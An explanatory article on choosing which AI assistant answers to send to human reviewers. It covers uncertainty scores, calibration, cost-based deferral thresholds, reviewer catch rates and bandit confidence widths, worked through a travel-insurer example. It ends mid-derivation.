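# Using model uncertainty to decide which AI assistant queries go to human reviewers

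## What it means to defer a query, and what kinds of uncertainty there are

Deferring a query means sending it to a human reviewer, with or without a machine's draft answer, instead of releasing that answer automatically. An AI assistant built on a large language model (a neural network that learns from text and writes its replies piece by piece) can answer far more questions than any staff can read, and some of the answers will be wrong. Social platforms have faced the same problem on a larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. Operators therefore need a rule for choosing what reviewers see. Most such rules use a measure of uncertainty, but "uncertain" can mean that an answer is probably wrong or that the operator has little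 evidence either way. A rule designed to detect one may be bad at detecting the other.

### One query among 10,000

Suppose a travel insurer's AI assistant receives 10,000 customer queries a day, and the insurer's reviewers can check 500. A customer who booked two flights separately missed the second because the first was late, and she asks whether her policy covers the loss. The model drafts a reply telling her that it does. The software then has the model answer the question nine more times and counts how many of the ten replies agree. Six are yes and four are no, so the sample agreement is 0.6. This is below the insurer's deferral threshold of 0.7, so the software sends the query and the draft to the review queue. A reviewer finds that the policy excludes separately booked connections, corrects the draft and sends it to the customer.

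If nine of the ten replies had agreed, the system would have accepted the draft and sent it to the customer within seconds. The insurer would then probably never have found out whether it was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies almost exactly this arrangement, in which a language model answers queries, experts have limited time for review, and the system learns whether an answer was correct only if an expert has dealt with the query.

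### Refusing, asking back and passing on

A system can handle a doubtful answer without sending it to a person, and the literature uses overlapping terms for the alternatives. One is abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. The paper's grounds for abstaining include an unanswerable question, low confidence in the reply, and a conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Abstaining takes no reviewer's time, but the customer with the missed connection still has no answer.

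Some queries are uncertain in ways that only the user can resolve. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A reviewer knows no better than the model which film the user meant, so it makes sense to ask the user. Similarly, under a routing prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the agent should ask the user only about the user's own preferences and intentions, and should get whatever it can from tools, policy text or calculation.

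In the free-form replies that *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) examines, models almost never refuse or ask a clarifying question on their own, though Anthropic's Claude models ask most often. An operator therefore cannot count on the model to hold back a doubtful answer, and needs a separate rule for deciding when to do so.

The remaining alternative is to send the query to a stronger model. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing, which picks one model from the query alone, from cascading, which tries a small model first and escalates if its response looks insufficient. Work on cascades, such as *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), also uses the term "deferral rule". In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a query moves from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion whenever the estimated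 chance that the small model will answer correctly falls below a threshold. The same formula can be used when the query goes to a person instead, but the supply of reviews is more limited. An operator can buy more computation by the minute, while the insurer's reviewers can handle only 500 queries a day.

### Coverage, risk and calibration

The error probability of a query is the chance that the assistant's answer to it is wrong. Nobody can observe it directly, because any single answer is either right or wrong, so a score such as sample agreement is at best a proxy for it. Researchers judge a rule that uses such a score by its coverage and its risk. Let g(x) be 1 if the system accepts the answer to query x and 0 if it defers. Coverage is the average of g(x) over all queries, which is the share that the assistant answers automatically. Risk is the error rate among the accepted answers, which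 equals the average of e(x)·g(x) over all queries divided by the coverage, where e(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

With 500 reviews for 10,000 queries, the insurer's coverage is 95%. Suppose that 800 of the day's drafts are wrong and that reviewers correct every error they see. If the system picks the 500 at random, about 40 of them will be wrong, and the other 760 errors will go out among the 9,500 accepted answers, a risk of 8%. If the system uses a decent score and reviewers get 200 of the errors, the risk falls to 6.3%. With a perfect score, all 500 reviewed drafts would be wrong, but 300 errors would still go out, a risk of 3.2%. Reducing the risk further would require more reviewers or a better model.

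*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how many inputs a model may have to decline to reach a low error rate. An image classifier with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was allowed to decline the images on which its confidence was lowest. It had to decline 21% of all images to bring the error rate among the rest below 1%. At the insurer's volume, that would mean more than 2,100 reviews a day. The choice of confidence score also mattered. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the network accepted 60% of images with a 10% error rate when the score was its highest output value. The error rate at the same coverage was more than 20% when the score measured how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

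The insurer must minimize risk while keeping coverage at or above 95%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call this the bounded-coverage model. They prove that its solution has the same form as when one instead fixes a maximum risk or assigns a penalty to each deferral: accept queries whose expected error is below some threshold, defer those above it, and choose at random for those exactly at it. The random choice matters here because ten sampled replies can produce only a handful of different agreement values, so many queries can tie at the threshold. If 300 queries have agreement below 0.7 and another 800 have agreement of exactly 0.7, the system defers all 300 and 200 chosen at random from the 800.

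If reviewers can take only a fixed number of queries, only the order of the scores matters. Their values matter when someone treats a score as a probability, for instance to weigh it against the cost of a review. Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the classical cost-based threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals when the probabilities it uses are wrong.

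A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Saketos and colleagues had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the agreement among the answers of the smallest model they plotted came close to its accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller. Stronger models will do better on such questions, but the difference between the two datasets is a reason to check calibration separately for each kind of query.

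A model's estimates of accuracy can be close to correct on average but far off in particular kinds of case. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how often predictions in a given kind of case were correct, and recorded how often each model chose to escalate to a human at each level of accuracy. They then withheld the accuracy figure and used the new escalation rate to infer each model's implicit estimate of it. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80% against an actual 78%, but they ranged from 38 points too low in one loan-approval condition to 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. With errors like these, a model would send reviewers too many correct loan decisions and too few of its mistakes on toxic comments, even though its average looks fine.

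To measure ordering alone, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC covers the whole range of scores, but the insurer acts only on the most uncertain 5%, so a score with a better AUROC may still send its reviewers fewer errors than one with a worse AUROC.

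### Uncertainty that more data would remove, and uncertainty that stays

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose the insurer has just started selling a winter-sports policy, and a customer asks whether it pays when an avalanche closes the resort. Reviewers have not yet checked any answers about this policy, so the assistant's error rate on such questions could be 2% or 40%. After a hundred reviews, the insurer would know roughly what the rate is.

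Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data there is. Suppose a customer who has insured two trips asks, "How much do I get back if I cancel?" without saying which trip. The insurer could review a million such questions and learn precisely how often the assistant picks the wrong trip, but it still wouldn't know which trip this customer means.

Human review can help with some aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty, because what counts as irreducible depends on what the score records, and a reviewer may have more information. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the machine has only the type of a post, and posts of one type differ in how harmful they are. More reviews improve its estimate of the spread within the type but never reveal the harm of the next post, so that uncertainty is aleatoric from the machine's side. A human who reads the post sees the harm at once. Similarly,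 if 15% of the insurer's answers with an agreement of 0.8 are wrong, no number of reviews will make it possible to pick them out from the agreement alone, but a reviewer with the policy document open can. Review does not help the customer with two trips, because only she knows the missing fact.

The word "data" is also ambiguous. It can mean training data, which might enable the model to answer the query correctly, or human reviews, which help the operator estimate how often the model is wrong. An assistant may have no information about ferry cancellations, while its operator, after reviewing a thousand of its answers about them, knows to within a few points that 40% are wrong. Such queries have a high error probability and almost no epistemic uncertainty about that probability.

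### Where the scores come from

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and the simplest confidence scores combine these probabilities over the whole answer. These scores take almost no extra computation, but they fall when the same correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

Sample agreement avoids this by comparing the meanings of repeated answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning in the same way, but measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It therefore rates a split of six, two and two as more uncertain than a split of six and four, although agreement is 0.6 in both. Both scores miss anything the model omits from every answer. For example, a model that learned about only one of the two Jungle Book films may give the same name in all ten answers, and neither score would show that the question was ambiguous.

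One can also ask the model how confident it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point to earlier work in which stated confidence beat token probabilities in some settings. Results vary, however. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces by following another player's instructions. They asked more questions when the beliefs elicited from them were more spread out, but that spread was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably.

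Software measures distance from past data using the query, without the answer. It converts the query's text into a list of numbers, then either measures how far the query is from earlier ones or estimates how densely they cluster around it. A large distance or a low density means the query is highly novel.

Confidence widths come from bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose an action and observe only that action's reward. Here, the width is the size of the interval around an error rate estimated from past observations, and it shrinks as reviewers check more similar queries. It therefore measures epistemic uncertainty about the error rate but does not show whether that rate is high.

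### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than language models. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow, working on pattern recognition, described the best possible rule for a machine that may reject an input instead of classifying it, which is to reject when the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out how rejections change the bounds on a classifier's error. Chow's rule requires a penalty for each rejection. Selective classification, a later line of work that includes Geifman and El-Yaniv's, uses coverage and risk instead, because in many applications nobody can name a meaningful penalty.

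Neither approach accounts for what happens to a rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, made this central to the problem, which they named learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them and the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain prediction. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every input.

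Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the resulting rule for when all errors are equally serious: defer if the classifier is no more likely than the expert to be right on that input. They train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier's training can focus on the cases the expert handles badly. An insurer that rents its language model usually cannot train the two together, and has to fit a deferral rule to the existing model.

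More recent work relaxes other assumptions. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, have the system choose among several experts and also decide what information to acquire for the one it picks. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, object that most earlier methods treat an expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases change it over time. Their deferral rule uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions. For the insurer, the 500th review of the day may be less reliable than the first.

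## When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs the travel insurer $4 of a reviewer's time, a wrong answer costs it $40 on average in refunds, complaints and extra work, and a right answer costs nothing. Releasing an answer with an error probability of e then costs 40e dollars on average. Sending it to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs $4 whether the draft was right or wrong, so review is cheaper when e is above 0.1. For the customer with the missed connection, six of ten replies agreed. If sample agreement is calibrated, her draft has an error probability of 0.4, and releasing it costs $16 on average, four times the cost of a review.

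In general, let c be the cost of a review, L the cost of a wrong answer, and e the probability that the answer is wrong. The system should defer when e > c/L. Confidence is 1 − e, so it should defer when confidence is below 1 − c/L, which is 90% here. The threshold depends only on the ratio c/L, so it is also 90% for a $400 review that might prevent a $4,000 error.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if confidence is calibrated. If the insurer lowers the threshold to 85%, it also releases answers with confidence between 85% and 90%. Errors in these answers have an expected cost of $4 to $6 per answer, while a review costs $4. If it raises the threshold to 95%, it pays $4 each to review answers whose expected error cost is only $2 to $4.

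Some errors cost more than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. It assumes that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and that a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should therefore send a prediction of "safe" to the reviewer when its error probability is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when it is above 33%. The insurer could also set a separate threshold for each kind of answer, because the draft already shows whether the possible mistake is wrongly telling a customer that she is covered or wrongly telling her that she is not. Either mistake may be the more costly one.

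The cost of a review is easy to underestimate. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which found that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. An operator should time its reviewers before setting a value for c.

The insurer can review only 500 queries a day, so its actual threshold is an agreement of 0.7, well below 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 would be right if each review cost $12. The extra $8 is what the insurer loses when one query takes a review slot that another could have used. Such a large gap is a good reason to hire more reviewers. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of reviews, the best policy is to pick the queries with the largest expected savings and stop early if no savings remain. Each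 further review then saves no more than the one before. Saketos and colleagues show that the threshold should also change with the backlog if unreviewed queries can wait.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer gets 6% of cases wrong. Deferring a query then costs $4 for the review plus 6% of $40 for the reviewer's errors, or $6.40. The insurer should defer when 40e is more than 6.40, so the threshold for e rises from 10% to 16%, and the confidence below which the system defers falls from 90% to 84%. In general, the system should defer when e > c/L + h, where h is the reviewer's error rate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives the same correction for a model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The model should escalate when its confidence is below the stronger model's accuracy minus the cost ratio. With the reviewer in place of the stronger model, that is 94% minus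 10%, or 84%.

This assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every query, but a badly worded policy clause may confuse the reviewer as much as the model. If the model is wrong on 30% of questions about the clause and the reviewer on 25%, a review reduces the chance of an error by only five percentage points. It saves $2 on average and costs $4, so the insurer should release the answer without review, even though its error probability is almost twice the 16% threshold.

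Review can also lower overall accuracy. Yu and colleagues prove that it does so whenever the reviewer is less accurate than the model on the deferred cases. In their river example, the model was right on 93.05% of those cases because the 1% threshold had sent many probably correct predictions to review. Simulated reviewers who were 90% accurate lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%.

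A drop in accuracy can be worth accepting if review prevents the expensive errors. When the simulated reviewers were only 70% accurate and the rule allowed for this, overall accuracy dropped to 84.2%. But the average cost was 1.56 units a day, where one unit is the price of a review, compared with about 2.6 for acting on every prediction without review. Most of the remaining mistakes were cheap false alarms. Making the model predict "too warm" more readily, without any reviewers, lowered the cost further, to about 0.6.

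### Biased confidence

If the assistant's stated confidence is always five points too high, a 90% threshold sends an answer to review only when its true probability of being correct is below 85%. The insurer then releases answers with error probabilities between 10% and 15%, and loses up to $2 on each compared with reviewing it. If stated confidence is always five points too low, the insurer reviews answers with error probabilities between 5% and 10%, and wastes up to $2 on each. A constant bias of μ moves the effective confidence threshold from its best value τ to τ − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. How fast it grows depends on how many queries lie between the two thresholds.

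A constant bias is easy to correct once the operator knows about it. The insurer could raise its threshold to 95% for the assistant that is five points overconfident. If the insurer always reviews the 500 least confident answers, it doesn't need a correction, because the bias doesn't change the order of the answers.

Bias that differs from case to case is harder to deal with, particularly when errors are so costly that the threshold is close to zero. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the error probability of each river prediction from six groups of signals. It ranked errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But using its estimates led to a cost of 0.57 a day, compared with 0.42 when the cost threshold was applied directly to the original model's confidence. The estimator had to distinguish error probabilities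 just below 1% from those just above it, after training on 1,195 examples, about 8% of them errors. It deferred 44% of days, compared with 31% for the simpler rule.

### Letting the model decide

An operator could skip these calculations and let the model choose when to escalate a query. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models weigh the costs in this choice. Their four main tasks used records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The prompt described a case and gave a statistic about similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated the case to a human.

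For each of the eight models, the researchers fitted a line to its escalation rates at different levels of accuracy to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 54% for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, and above 91% for GPT-5-nano, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold of 54% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 91% if it costs about eleven times as much. The basic prompts mentioned no costs, so neither threshold was wrong. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have unintentionally cut the implied cost of an error to about a fifth.

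The overconfidence described earlier did not always make a model less cautious. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but was among the models most inclined to escalate when it had the statistic.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

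| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B was more effective still. Its training data consisted of worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The fine-tuned model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every dataset and with every wording of the costs, including 100% of the time on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

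However, the prompt had supplied the accuracy figure, so this mostly tested whether the model could weigh errors against escalations. Without the figure, the fine-tuned model was right about 84% of the time. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error was treated as four times as bad as an escalation, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. If an operator has a reliable accuracy figure for each query, ordinary code can compare it with the threshold and make the choice instead of the model.

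Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Models earned one point for a right answer, got nothing for abstaining, and lost λ points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This is the same cost rule, because compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. A penalty of nine points gives the familiar 90% threshold. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models kept answering almost every question.

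The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of ten or more from −0.54 to −0.09, after scaling for the size of the penalty. All ten models in their results improved, but every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The threshold didn't work properly because the models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, averaged 89% confidence, and its calibration error was about 50 points. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to check.

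How often a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" as a possible answer sharply increased abstention in every model tested. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. An operator who lets a model escalate queries might therefore fill the review queue with ones it would have answered correctly.

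### Whether to review the riskiest answers first

If all errors are equally harmful and equally easy for reviewers to fix, reviewers should first check the answers most likely to be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026) shows the benefit in a system that extracts data from clinical trial reports into tables and flags entries on which two AI agents disagree. The flagged 15.6% of entries contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of entries at random raised it to only 93.0%.

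But some errors are harder for reviewers to fix than others. Suppose one of the insurer's answers is 80% likely to be wrong, but checking it requires an airline's internal records, so a reviewer could correct an error only one time in ten. Another answer, about a baggage limit, is 40% likely to be wrong, and a reviewer with the policy open could correct an error nine times in ten. Reviewing the first answer removes 0.08 errors on average, and reviewing the second removes 0.36. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks answers by review value, which is the estimated risk of error, times the chance that a reviewer could correct it, times its severity, divided by the cost of the review.

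They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, after introducing errors into half of them. With only 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, even a perfect queue would leave 60% of the errors unreviewed. A queue based on risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed, and one based on review value left 60.0%. The results after repair differed much more: 88.1% of the wrong answers were still wrong with the risk queue, compared with 71.6% with the review-value queue. The risk queue contained about 43 repairable errors, and the review-value queue about 102.

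The researchers used fixed rules based on the source data to decide which errors were repairable, and no person repaired any of them. Altered numbers and reversed directions, such as "rose" instead of "fell", were always repairable because the evidence contained the right value. About half of the unsupported additions were repairable. Wrong conclusions and overstated claims never counted as repairable. Yet the insurer's reviewer read the policy and corrected the wrong conclusion given to the customer with the missed connection. A real reviewer could also withhold an answer that was beyond repair, but the benchmark gives no credit for that.

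The test also somewhat favors the review-value queue. That queue used a predicted type for each error and a preset score for how easily reviewers could correct it, from 1.00 for altered numbers to 0.09 for overstated claims. The repair rules did not use these scores, but they depended largely on the same error types. When the researchers raised the two ratings behind each score by 0.2, the queue lost its advantage, and 88.8% of wrong answers remained after repair, compared with 88.1% for the risk queue.

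Half of the benchmark's answers were wrong, a far higher share than most operators would see. When the researchers reduced the share to 10%, the review-value queue kept its advantage, leaving 54.1% of errors in place after repair, compared with 65.1% for the risk queue. In the main test, however, the review-value queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed because it favored altered numbers, which the researchers had rated among the least severe. When they weighted errors by severity, the unreviewed share was 66.8% for the review-value queue and 54.9% for the risk queue.

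The experiment is good evidence that two queues can catch the same number of errors and still differ in how much they help. It cannot show how large the difference would be with human reviewers. The insurer could find out by recording how often its reviewers turn a wrong draft into a right answer for each type of question.

### How well people check AI answers

A reviewer can fail by approving a wrong answer or by spoiling a right one. If reviewers catch a share k of wrong drafts and spoil none of the right ones, a review prevents an error with probability k·e, so the system should defer when e > c/(kL). The threshold in *Queue & AI* (2026) also rises with the cost of the reviewer's time and falls as reviews become more effective. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 10% when reviewers catch every error and 20% when they catch half.

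*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the lowest recent catch rate. Claude Code is a coding assistant that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one partway through the session. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the insurer's reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, a review would be worth its cost only for answers at least 74% likely to be wrong. At 5%, no review would be worthwhile, because a $4 review would save an average of $2 even if the answer were certain to be wrong.

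Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving commands is more repetitive than checking replies to customers. In actual use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to check some kinds of request more carefully than others.

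People also miss many errors even when they are told to look for them. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored educational videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons in front of them. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong and told the experts to verify its scores. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They changed their own scores only about a fifth of the time when the AI's score was a planted error, but that need not be a failure, because an expert who rejected the AI's score could keep their own.

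If reviewers caught 44% of wrong drafts, the insurer's threshold for review would be a 23% chance of error. If they also introduced errors into 10% of correct drafts, the threshold would be 37%. At that error probability, e, the errors they prevent, 0.44e, exceed the errors they introduce, 0.1(1 − e), by the cost ratio of 0.1.

A wrong draft can also lead reviewers to do worse than they would alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and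 resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy significantly below baseline in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. It also cites evidence that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to verify.

This matters for a review queue because a good deferral rule fills the queue with drafts that are likely to be wrong. The insurer could send reviewers the riskiest queries without the drafts. If the Dartmouth finding applies to these reviewers, answering without a draft may not take them longer.

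Other studies found that people catch most errors. According to *For the record*, a review of speech software for clinical notes, human editing reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That would correspond to a catch rate of about 88% and a threshold of 11%. But editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft note in simulations, and omissions were especially hard to spot. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and the cardiologists overseeing it identified fabrications most of the time.

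Professionals also do not approve everything they see. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI had drafted for them. But many of the messages needed no reply, and the low rate does not show that the professionals rejected the right drafts.

These catch rates come from very different tasks, so the insurer can't use them to predict its own. Its rate may depend partly on how often reviewers expect to find an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewers were AI models. When their instructions gave the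 error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up every time. The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of extra work later.

A well-chosen queue may therefore make reviewers more careful. About 8% of all the insurer's drafts are wrong, but with the decent score from the earlier example, 40% of the drafts in the queue are wrong (200 of 500). If the insurer hired more reviewers and lowered its threshold, the queue would contain a larger share of correct drafts, and reviewers might start to miss more of the wrong ones. The catch rate and the threshold would then depend on each other, so the insurer would need to measure the catch rate again each time it changed the threshold.

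One way to measure the catch rate is to slip known errors into the queue, although *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Another is to have a second reviewer recheck some of the approved drafts without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The catch rate also matters for random audits of accepted answers. If reviewers catch 44% of errors, an audit that finds errors in 3% of answers suggests a true error rate of almost 7%.

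## How bandit algorithms measure what has not yet been learned

The cost rule compares an error probability with a threshold, but the insurer can only estimate that probability from answers its reviewers have already checked. An estimate from five reviews is less reliable than one from 5,000. Bandit algorithms measure this difference in reliability because they need it to determine when an option with little data is worth trying.

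### The bonus for rarely tried actions

Suppose the insurer's website can show a customer one of two help pages, and a page succeeds if the customer doesn't need to contact the insurer afterwards. Page A has succeeded with 540 of 900 customers, and page B with 50 of 100. If the site always shows the page with the better record, it may stop showing the better page after a few early failures and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Garivier and Cappé (2011) point out in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* that a bad start like this can keep an algorithm on the worse option for a very long time.

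Upper-confidence-bound algorithms avoid most of this by adding a bonus to each action's average reward and choosing the action with the highest total. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed the best-known version, UCB1. After t rounds, the bonus for an action with n trials is √(2 ln t / n). After 1,000 customers, the bonus is 0.12 for page A and 0.37 for page B. The totals are 0.72 and 0.87, so the site shows page B. Customers benefit if page B is better, and otherwise its bonus shrinks with each trial until page A leads again. The ln t term slowly raises the bonus of a page that isn't being shown, so the site never drops a page for good.

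Garivier and Cappé call this approach optimistic because the algorithm treats each action as if it were as good as past observations allow. It spends few rounds on worse actions. Suppose the two pages' true success rates are 60% and 50%. By Cesa-Bianchi's bound in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, over a million customers UCB1 averages at most about 2,200 fewer successes than always showing the better page, while choosing at random would average 50,000 fewer.

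The insurer can also use the bonus by itself to measure how little information past reviews provide about a new query. Used this way, the bonus is called the confidence width.

### The width for a simple count

Suppose reviewers have checked n answers about ferry cancellations and found that a share p̂ of them were wrong. The true error rate is p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations between 0 and 1, limits how far apart the two can be. The probability that they differ by w or more is at most 2e^(−2nw²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for w gives the width:

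w = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05, the width is 13.6 percentage points after 100 reviews and 6.8 after 400. It shrinks as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many reviews. By the same formula, a width of five points requires 738 reviews, and a width of one point requires about 18,400. Completing 18,400 reviews for a single type of question would take all of the insurer's reviewers 37 days.

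Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of reviews fixed in advance. If the insurer recalculates after every review, it has more chances to be misled. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proves a bound that holds for every number of reviews at once. After 100 reviews, it gives a width of about 16.4 points, compared with 13.6 from Hoeffding's inequality.

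### The width with several features

Unlike separate counts, the linear form of the width takes into account what reviews of one kind of question can reveal about another. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses the linear form in LinUCB, an algorithm that chose news articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page.

LinUCB describes each case by a feature vector x, a list of d numbers. It assumes that the expected outcome is xᵀθ*, which means multiplying each feature by an unknown weight and adding up the results. The vector θ* contains the weights. For the insurer, the outcome y is 1 if a reviewer finds an error and 0 otherwise. After n reviews, the algorithm has a matrix

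V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ

Here xᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th reviewed query. Its outer product xᵢxᵢᵀ is a d-by-d table in which the entry in row j and column k is feature j times feature k. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The positive number λ is the regularizing term, which ensures that V has an inverse and pulls the estimated weights towards zero. Those estimated weights are θ̂ = V⁻¹(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ), and the width for a new query x is

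β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive this by writing each outcome as yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ* + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise. Substituting this into the formula for θ̂ gives the error of the estimate:

xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ* = xᵀV⁻¹(x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ) − λxᵀV⁻¹θ*

The first part comes from noise in past outcomes, and the second is the bias from regularization. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, makes it possible to take the factor √(xᵀV⁻¹x) out of both. The remaining factor is at most

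β = R√(2 ln(√(det V / λᵈ) / δ)) + S√λ

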